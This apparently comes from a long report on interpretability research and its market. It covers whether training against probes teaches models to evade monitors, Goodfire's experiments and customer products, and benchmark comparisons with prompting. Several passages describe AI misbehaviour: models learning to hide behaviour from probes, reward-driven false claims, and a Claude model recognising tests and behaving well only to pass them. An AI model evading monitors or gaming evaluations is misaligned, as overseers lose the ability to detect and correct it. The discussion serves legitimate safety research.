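Critics call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the poster asked whether Goodfire was managing the risk properly. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A model trained to satisfy a detector of bad behaviour learns to evade the detector and keeps behaving badly.
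2. Developers need interpretability as an independent check, because a model's behaviour can be misleading.
3. Training on interpretability therefore destroys a check that developers need.

Evasion occurs when training can directly adjust the activations a probe reads. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers penalised a model whenever a fixed probe detected compliance with harmful requests. The penalty could fall to zero while the model went on complying. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a penalty applied at layer 19 reduced the accuracy of previously trained probes from about layer 6 onwards. Moving an old probe to another of those layers therefore wouldn't restore its accuracy.

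In both of these studies, though, a newly trained probe could still detect the harmful behaviour. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had found the same for toxic language. It also found that probes stayed fairly accurate when the researchers used probes in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Probes lost much more accuracy when the researchers used a separate classifier instead.

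Training against a probe can stop that probe from detecting a behaviour without hiding the behaviour from every other probe. This is less reassuring for deception than for toxicity, because training a new probe requires examples that researchers already know to be deceptive. If a model has learned to deceive them, they may not have any such examples.

Goodfire's main reply to the objection is that its frozen copy prevents this kind of evasion. Its strongest evidence is that the reward probes worked about as well on the retrained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. If the model had learned to disguise false claims internally, the probes should have become worse at choosing good corrections. Goodfire concluded that the model's behaviour had been far easier to change than its representations. But this comparison used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledged that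 more training might change the result.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides some outside support. It describes an experiment that gave a three-billion-parameter model logic problems and rewarded it partly for a claim that it hadn't proved. Under some rewards, the model learned to make this claim almost every time, even when it was false. A probe trained before the reinforcement learning could still read the true answer from the model's activations. The reward didn't involve the probe, so the model had no incentive to fool it. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model much less honest without erasing the truth from its activations.

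One commenter on Nanda's post thought reinforcement learning might be worse than sending gradients through a probe, because gradients would probably break only that probe, whereas a model that learned from rewards might find a way of thinking that evades many probes at once. Another pointed out that developers have long used reward models, which are much like probes on a model's last layer, apparently without ruining interpretability. Goodfire's experiment is some evidence against the first commenter's fear, but it tested only the probes that had supplied the reward.

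### Whether a separate check can survive

A check on internals has become more urgent since Goodfire published its essay. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning silently, developers will have to rely more on activations to find out why a model acted as it did.

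Nanda nevertheless doubted that interpretability was good enough yet to serve as a final check. He didn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports experimental. Critics could reply that an immature check is still worth protecting, especially if it is likely to improve.

McGrath accepted that the tension was real and proposed using separate methods for training and testing. Training needs methods that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders or parameter decomposition, because they run constantly. A final test happens once, so developers could use slower methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. He conceded in Goodfire's essay that this remained hypothetical. Many interpretability methods share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learns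 to evade one might evade several.

Critics see this uncertainty as a reason for caution. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning and its internals. If they train on its internals and the warning signs disappear, they may have fixed the problem or only taught the model to hide it, and they have no deeper level to check. One critic of Nanda's post also expected labs to adopt a profitable technique unless somebody had shown that it hides bad behaviour, but thought labs should first have to show that it doesn't.

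Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, which don't necessarily all fail at once. A nonlinear probe may work where a linear one fails, and an activation oracle may work where both fail. He thought other researchers could easily test whether Goodfire's methods hide bad behaviour, even if Goodfire never ran the test. This is true of published experiments on small models, but outsiders can't run the test on a closed model that a lab has trained in secret.

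Some critics also doubted that splitting up the gradient makes much difference. JBlack, replying to *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, argued that it would help only if researchers could correctly interpret every component, because learning would otherwise shift into the components they didn't understand. That standard seems too strict for the pirate example, where the model has an easy alternative and no need for a hidden one, but it is more reasonable for a behaviour that helps the model earn its reward, such as cheating on a test.

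Steven Byrnes, another respondent, had no opinion on Goodfire but thought some form of training on internals could be very valuable. He compared it to human compassion. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's own model of the world. Compassion usually lasts for life, which suggested to Byrnes that rewards based on internal states don't always get gamed. He also thought that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards would make matters worse, and that nobody yet had a good theory of which ones.

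### The defence of the research

Nanda thought it odd to single out Goodfire, since he, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the safety nonprofit FAR had all worked on using internals in training. Every training method optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he saw no reason in principle to forbid measures based on internals while allowing those based on behaviour. Internals might even be the best place to specify some goals. For example, a developer may want to reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reason, which behaviour alone often doesn't reveal.

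Nanda expected the most trouble from methods that keep retraining their probes, because these put pressure on a model to become unreadable to probes in general. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* later reported that models trained against continuously updated probes behaved better, and that fresh probes could still detect the target behaviour about as well as before. This makes the outcome he feared less likely for training of that length, though he had been thinking of what would happen eventually under continued pressure.

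Nanda also thought the debate was premature in practice, because changing a frontier lab's training software would be a "massive pain". When a commenter asked why adding a probe's score to the reward would be so complicated, he conceded that this version would be much easier than the others. He still expected it to be annoying, especially if the lab had to keep retraining the probe, but someone replied that the changes would take a few days at most. Goodfire's hallucination study used a probe in the reward, so technical difficulty would do little to stop labs from using that method.

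The sharpest criticism concerned Goodfire's commercial motives. After *themanxloiner's shortform* asked whether the Series B was a big deal, one critic worried that a company now existed to measure misalignment with interpretability and train against the measurement. McGrath answered that he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only if researchers had found a strong solution for keeping training and testing separate. He thought frontier labs would make "terrible customers" anyway, because they are so few and could easily develop the methods themselves. He and Nanda saw intentional design as only one of several directions at Goodfire.

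But he would not promise to refuse frontier labs as customers, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools. The critic replied that labs would be more likely to buy Goodfire than its services, which would avoid most of the obstacles McGrath had listed. Later in 2026, OpenAI was reportedly interested in buying the company, which makes this a serious point. McGrath's condition binds Goodfire only as long as people who share his view control the company.

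### Predicting what a dataset will teach

In June 2026, Goodfire's next major project, *Predictive Data Debugging*, introduced a method for finding out what a dataset would teach a model before training on it. The project relied less than Goodfire's earlier work on rewarding a model for satisfying a detector.

The main test used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Bhalla and colleagues ran both answers through a version of Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. A feature scored +1 if it was active only in the better answer, −1 if only in the other, and 0 otherwise. They then grouped related features and similar pairs, and compared each group of pairs with the rest of the dataset.

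Suppose features connected with refusal average −0.30 in pairs about dangerous requests and −0.05 in other pairs. The difference is −0.25, so the method predicts that training will make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Subtracting the average for other pairs corrects for features that are more common in chosen answers generally, perhaps because those answers are longer.

The researchers then trained the model on Dolci and measured how its features had changed. Their predictions had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes between groups of features. A second version of the method, which looks for changes on particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of its groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have much effect on the model. Both tests used prompts from Dolci and measured the outcome with the same kind of features,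 so these figures don't show how well the method predicts a model's response to unfamiliar prompts.

The method found several behaviors that the training data taught unintentionally. In some pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction and the rejected one refused. After training, the model helped with a thriller-writing request about illegally modifying a gun, which it had previously refused. Removing the effect of these examples restored the refusals without losing the general improvement from training. The model also learned to provide links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire could only partly fix these two problems. It also found an odd set of stories in which fish die from the smell of characters passing gas in a pond.

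To test the remedies on a known problem, Bhalla and colleagues added mentions of goblins to the training data for 5% of prompts. The model then brought up goblins in about half its answers. Four remedies each greatly reduced the problem: steering the model during training, subtracting a goblin score from the reward, removing the relevant words from the data, and adding a prompt during training that asked for goblins. The test is better evidence that the remedies work than that the method can discover an unknown problem, because the researchers built their goblin detector from examples made for the purpose. The added prompt doesn't require access to the model's internals, but a developer has to know what to put in it.

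The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Dolci and uses it to train its Olmo models. In September 2026, it published its own account of how preference training made Olmo more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, and how Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in Dolci. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 releases the data, the training recipe and copies of the model from different stages of training. Leon Bergen of Goodfire said the team could change one component and compare the result with the official Olmo model, so it didn't have to guess which part of the process was responsible.

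Ai2 published the account partly to promote its open models, so it is not an independent assessment of Goodfire's method. But a separate study, *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, also found that preference training made Olmo-3-7B less safe, after two earlier stages had made it safer. Goodfire had also tested the remedy in an earlier experiment on OLMo 2 7B, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Removing the pairs that a probe flagged reduced a harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their chosen and rejected answers reduced it by 78%.

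Changing the data before training avoids much of the dispute about evasion because the model is never rewarded for fooling a detector. The detector can still miss examples, and the model will learn from them. Steering the model or changing its reward based on a feature score still uses the model's internals in training, so the critics' objection applies to both.

### From small models to frontier models

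All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. The largest in the data debugging work had 70 billion parameters, and the hallucination study used one with 12 billion. A larger model may represent the same idea in more ways, which would give training more ways to avoid detection by a probe. It may also have clearer and more consistent features, which would help Goodfire's methods. Results from small models can't show which effect is stronger.

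The choice of behaviour matters at least as much as model size. Gemma already had information about which of its claims were false, and telling the truth was an easier way to earn the reward than evading the probe. For a frontier model trained to complete difficult tasks, cheating may earn more reward than honest work. If a probe penalises the cheating, hiding it could be easier than giving it up. The hallucination experiment provides no evidence about that case.

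Frontier models also increasingly work as agents that take hundreds of steps, whereas Goodfire's probes judged short corrections to a single answer. McGrath listed these long tasks among the unsolved problems for intentional design because they involve so much information and so many random choices. He also listed the problem that features can change their meaning as training continues. A run of 360 training steps gives them little time to do so.

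A frontier lab could test Goodfire's proposal by training a model with one set of interpretability methods and teaching it a harmful behaviour. Investigators who know nothing about that behaviour would then try to find it with a different set of methods. Goodfire's hallucination study tested only whether its own probes still worked after training.

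## Comparisons between interpretability and simpler methods

A company that wants its chatbot to behave differently can rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further on examples) or have a second model judge every answer. Since early 2025, several research teams have compared these options directly with methods that use model internals. The results have mostly been disappointing for sparse autoencoders and better for simple probes.

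### Single neurons as detectors and controls

The newest comparison, from November 2026, tested whether individual neurons could replace tools that researchers have to train. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons in models with downloadable weights. The choice depended on the passages that activate each neuron, automatically generated descriptions, and a readout of what the neuron adds to the model's output. They then used the neurons to detect harmful text and to steer the models.

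The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with labelled examples would do better to train a classifier. Neurons could be useful when no examples exist yet, for instance just after somebody discovers a new kind of misuse. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained steering methods, but this is a weaker reason to buy, because the trained methods also work by changing activations, and such methods had already done worse than prompting in the best-known benchmark.

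### AxBench

That benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), came from Stanford and compared 15 methods on two tasks. In the steering task, a method has to make a model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated instruction. In the detection task, it has to determine whether a text contains the concept.

The team used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, because good sparse autoencoders for them were already public. It took 500 concepts from the labels of those autoencoders' features. For each concept, it generated 144 training examples, half containing the concept, at less than $0.00006 each, so a full training set cost less than a cent. The detection test included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense.

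For steering, a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer with no points on even one of the three scores 0 overall, so a method can't succeed by mentioning bridges throughout the answer and ignoring the instruction.

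| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
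| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

The table leaves out five methods that did not come close to the best on both tasks. For steering, "prompting" means that a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the request. For detection, it means that a judge model read the text and rated how strongly the concept was present. Difference in means is about the simplest method that uses the model's internals. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as both a detector and a steering pattern.

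Any answer that earns points on all three criteria scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that sparse autoencoders produced such an answer at most one time in six. Prompting did so at least 44% of the time. Prompting's average also rose with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the sparse autoencoders' average stayed at about 0.17. Today's commercial models follow instructions far better than either Gemma model, so prompting has probably become even harder to beat at this task.

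Methods that were good at detection were not necessarily good at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using the training examples to pick autoencoder features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Evidently, a direction can separate two sets of texts without being one the model uses to write them.

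The detection scores should be read with some caution, since counting words did nearly as well as the probes. Most of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary, unlike deception, for example. Wu and colleagues also warned that the autoencoders' poor results were partly due to their automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a feature labelled "bridges" actually responds to the word "span", steering with it will fail even if the feature itself is good.

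### A rebuttal with better labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on the problem of labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and ran them through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They tuned the steering strength for each feature.

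With these labels, steering scores on several forums were about as high as AxBench's LoRA score of roughly 0.6 on this model. Prompting still scored higher, but the gap had mostly closed on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. The features did what their labels suggested, and steering scored lower mainly because it made the answers less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen called feature steering "controlled damage", which they thought made it less useful in production.

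The rebuttal shows that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders, but the rebuttal's own test was easier in one way. AxBench drew its concepts from the whole list of feature labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag. A customer usually has a particular behaviour in mind, and the autoencoder may have no good feature for it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, another 2026 paper, suggests that such gaps are common. It tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial data, but nobody can check because their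 true features are unknown.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and trained the ones that AxBench used. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect when a user wants help with something harmful, which AI companies already need to do.

They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features, such as "violence" or "danger", should be less likely than an ordinary one to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. The team therefore trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. It also included prompts that only look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

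The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that combined around 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

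Part of the problem was that the autoencoders discarded relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones, the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the datasets. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, since only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this before training its probes, so the autoencoders contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published the same year, found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws, and that adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same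 researchers, says they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they looked hard for a better baseline.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind's test was unfair to sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers, because the test was about whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person look at the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Neel Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons he had lost confidence in autoencoders. They had also failed other practical tests and had many known flaws, and their few successes seemed contrived. He thought that if they were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them.

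Marks also argued that a linear probe used purely as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody learns anything from the direction it finds. In judging the market, sales of probes would count as sales of work on model internals, because a probe needs access to them. But any competent machine learning engineer can train a probe, and a company that sells them doesn't need most of the research on features and circuits that Goodfire's investors paid for.

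### DeepMind's change of approach

In the December 2025 post announcing DeepMind's pivot away from complete reverse engineering, Smith, Nanda and their colleagues criticised how they had spent much of 2024. They had tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how accurate the tool had to be to be useful. They had learned much more from trying to use it for specific tasks.

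They now start with a goal that matters for safety and choose a measurable task as a proxy for it. If success at the task would not convince them that they had made progress towards the goal, they choose another task. They try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning first, and develop more complicated methods only if those fail. They did not rule out that ambitious reverse engineering would eventually work, and they did not think everyone should stop pursuing it.

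One commenter objected that important discoveries rarely come from this kind of planning, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argued that DeepMind judges interpretability and black-box methods by the same results, even though interpretability has drawbacks that black-box methods avoid. According to the paper, the research that survives is then whatever improves a number, whether or not anybody understands the model better.

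This is a reasonable worry about how to fund science, but it doesn't help a company that sells interpretability, because its customers will make the same comparison with simpler methods and include the extra costs.

### Cammarata's essay on readable neurons

Those extra costs would fall if interpretability were much easier than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that it is. In Cammarata's view, superposition explains much less than researchers believed, and most neurons already have understandable functions, so researchers can study them directly.

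He started with the evidence that had convinced him of the opposite. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to retrieve. When he looked again, he found that no later layer did. He also retrained the model with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were.

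For language models, he estimated from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He attributed most of the apparent confusion to neurons developing new functions from old ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

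Cammarata acknowledged that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what the researcher counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. He included a number mainly because early readers wanted one, and he described it as a rough guide.

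### What the neuron study measured

Goodfire's companion study provided more formal tests in November. Tigges and colleagues worked with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks (experts).

For their best-known result, a 2.9% rise in loss, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The 320 change from token to token, so this measures what the model needs for one token, and it may still need nearly all of its neurons across many tokens. A 2.9% rise in loss is also not negligible. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives the correct next token would typically fall by about 6%, since e^(−0.058) ≈ 0.94. The average could also hide much larger damage to a rare ability.

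inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which does not use experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Goodfire's 7.8% is thus well below what at least some other models need. And although larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, they needed more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 model required about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so a complete explanation of one prediction would have to cover far more neurons.

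Tigges and colleagues also traced which neurons activate a given neuron and which use its output, then grouped the cases in which it plays the same role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is the closest test of Cammarata's main claim because it examines what a neuron does in the network as well as which texts activate it.

The remaining tests evaluated descriptions of neurons that AI agents wrote after running experiments. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because a description such as "sports" could pass even if the neuron responds only to baseball. A harder test measured how much of the damage from switching off a neuron could be repaired by simulating its activity from the description. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable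 damage, but only where the neuron was highly active. In a third test, new texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers outside Goodfire, found something similar when they looked at what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, by promoting the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

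Other researchers at Anthropic still hold the older view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published in August 2026, before Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. It also addresses a problem that would remain even if neurons were readable. The parts of a network communicate through a limited number of dimensions, so the weights can link unrelated components. A researcher who reads the weights as a wiring diagram will see connections that the model never uses.

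### The critics and their replies

Chris Potts, a Stanford professor and co-author of AxBench, said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, who gave the 0.01% estimate, thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand. Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

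Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that he was not offering a full solution. He accepted that it was still uncertain how much combinations of neurons matter.

These criticisms came before Goodfire published its neuron study, which partly answers Potts's first point by replacing informal audits with measurements that others can repeat. The study does less to answer Hilton, because a list of neuron descriptions is far from an explanation of how a model plans an attack or proves a theorem.

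The critique by testingthewaters concerned the texts that Goodfire used. People want interpretability so that they can anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, but ordinary text mostly shows how neurons behave in familiar ones. The post suggested trying random words, system prompts, jailbreaks, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and made-up patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It also proposed testing whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

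That is a good baseline, and a comparison with it would tell customers roughly what they want to know. Shone and Dunlap's work on harmful text partly addresses this by comparing neurons with keyword searches and trained classifiers. But it tested whether neurons can recognise a kind of text, which is easier than predicting what a model will do next.

### Where looking inside has an advantage

The strongest advantage so far is lower running cost. A linear probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds only a few thousand multiplications per token, while a judge model has to read the whole text again with billions of weights. In AxBench, the best probes were barely more accurate than the judge (0.94 against 0.93), so cost would be the main reason to choose a probe. The saving could be large for a popular chatbot. Goodfire found a similar advantage in its hallucination study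 when it used probes instead of a judge with web search during training.

A model's internals can also reveal something that its output conceals. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Smith and his colleagues used this case to introduce their approach, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed out that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Behavioural tests alone had missed the problem, although some of the 8% might be a side effect, because subtracting a pattern can change a model in other ways too.

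Shone and Dunlap found a similar case in "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. A model scores worse on questions about cyberattacks after this training, so a behavioural test would suggest that it worked. But their study of the model's neurons indicated that most of the methods they tested hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This matters to a company that releases a model's weights, because someone else might be able to recover the hidden knowledge.

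Scientific models are a more speculative case. A model trained on DNA can't be prompted in English, so the method that performed best on AxBench isn't available. Jørgensen and Hansen suggested that their labelling procedure could also be used on models of images or brain recordings, but they tested it only on text. Even without prompting, a biologist could fit an ordinary statistical model to the same data and might learn just as much.

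None of these studies gives a customer a reason to control what a chatbot writes through its activations rather than with a good prompt. The evidence for using sparse autoencoders is also weak when a company already has examples of what it wants to detect. Marks thinks that interpretability will be most valuable where such examples are impossible to get. For example, a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what its user wants to hear may give identical answers, so no set of answers would distinguish them. His own best demonstration removed the influence of gender from a classifier without any data labelled by gender, but simply deleting the gendered words also worked well.

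## What customers have used interpretability for

A company deciding whether to pay for interpretability has to weigh the cost of building a tool and the drawbacks of depending on its supplier, as well as the tool's benchmark scores. Most public evidence on how companies decide comes from Goodfire, which has offered a programming interface called Ember, custom research for partners, and an AI research agent called Silico.

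### From Ember to Silico

On 23 December 2024, Goodfire released Ember, an application programming interface (API) that let developers use sparse autoencoders to read and change the features of two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire ran the models and autoencoders on its own servers, so developers didn't have to set anything up. It said the first users included Rakuten, a Japanese internet company; Apollo Research; and Haize Labs, which tests AI models for weaknesses.

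A developer could describe the behaviour she wanted, and Ember would choose features to strengthen. She could also write a rule that strengthened the model's refusal feature whenever a jailbreak pattern appeared. In another demonstration, Goodfire used three features, including "partial ownership stakes" and "business expansion", to classify the mood of financial texts. The classifier was right 75% of the time, but the announcement included no score for a prompted model on the same texts.

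Goodfire charged for Ember by the amount of text. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that the price was $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer that ran the larger model at the limit, day and night, would process 2,160 million tokens in a 30-day month and pay

2,160 × $1.90 ≈ $4,100

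A hundred such customers would have brought in only about $5 million a year, before computing costs. Contrary also reported that Ember's traffic was nearly tripling every month, but did not give the volume. Hundreds of the users were researchers, who tend to have small budgets.

Goodfire also made the sparse autoencoders that powered Ember free for anyone to download, according to its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025). A company with its own engineers and computers could then do much of the same work without paying Goodfire.

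Editing models also proved harder than Goodfire had hoped. In 2024, chief executive Eric Ho told VentureBeat that users could remove or enhance a specific feature to fix bugs. A year later, in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he said Goodfire hadn't "quite cracked" precise edits without unintended side effects.

Users of an Ember demonstration had found that weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, explained part of the problem in the 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview *Thinking in Silico*. He said that models arrange some concepts along curves, such as the days of the week around a circle, while ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line. A straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the inside of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day.

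By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for interpreting many kinds of models. Goodfire's researchers used it in custom projects, sometimes working inside the partner's team. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, wrote that these projects "can easily reach 7 figures". Balsam didn't dispute the figure when Labenz mentioned seven-figure deals to him.

Goodfire introduced Silico in April 2026. It began as an internal tool and has since replaced Ember as the product the company promotes. A user asks a question about a model, and an AI agent plans experiments, runs them on a computing cluster and presents the results with the code so that the user can check them. Goodfire aims Silico at companies that train or fine-tune their own models, and at first asked them to request access.

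By August 2026 a subscription cost $1,000 a month. According to Balsam, that buys enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 each. Customers can spend the credit on AI tokens or computing time, and those who use their own cluster pay nothing extra. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire was "not currently making significant money" at this price. Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of what customers pay goes to those companies.

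Baseten, an early Silico user that runs AI models for other companies, has studied how to shrink the memory a model needs while it writes an answer. Prime Intellect, an AI training company and also an early user, is automating the later stages of training. Another early user had a model that kept starting its answers with the same token after reinforcement learning, and made the answers varied again by editing the model's weights instead of repeating the training.

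Paying for the weight edit would count as demand for interpretability because the edit depended on access to the model's internals, but paying to automate a training process might not. Balsam called Silico "a pretty general purpose tool" for machine learning research. That may help it sell, but it will make it harder to tell how much of its revenue reflects demand for interpretability.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

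Rakuten is the best-documented case of a company using Goodfire's methods in a product. It has more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, and its AI agents send some of these users' messages to outside model providers. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the messages before sending them. The two companies started working together in 2024, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

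Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) explains how the filter works. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model as a "sidecar" and doesn't write a reply. A sparse autoencoder expresses the layer 12 activations as a combination of features from a dictionary of 32,768. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, uses the active features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or none of these.

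For privacy reasons, the team could not train on real customers' data, so it trained on messages written by a language model and then tested the filter on real ones, which varied more in format and length. It compared the filter with probes that read the activations directly, attention probes (which can combine information from several tokens), and a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

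The main measure was recall, the share of the personal data that a method finds. The sparse autoencoder probes had higher recall on real messages than the other probes, and their recall dropped less from artificial to real data. But the fine-tuned DeBERTa found as many items as the sparse autoencoder probes when the test required each item's exact boundaries, and more when finding at least half of an item was enough.

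The advantage over other probes surprised Goodfire, since Google DeepMind had found that sparse autoencoders made probes worse on unfamiliar prompts. Goodfire suggested several reasons, including its smaller dictionary and the need to judge individual tokens rather than whole prompts. Language may also matter, because in a separate test on the artificial data, sparse autoencoder probes did better than ordinary ones on Japanese and mixed text, but not on English alone. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese, so the result may not carry over to a company whose customers write in English.

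Goodfire also compared the filter with language models that it prompted to find personal data. It used the F1 score, which combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

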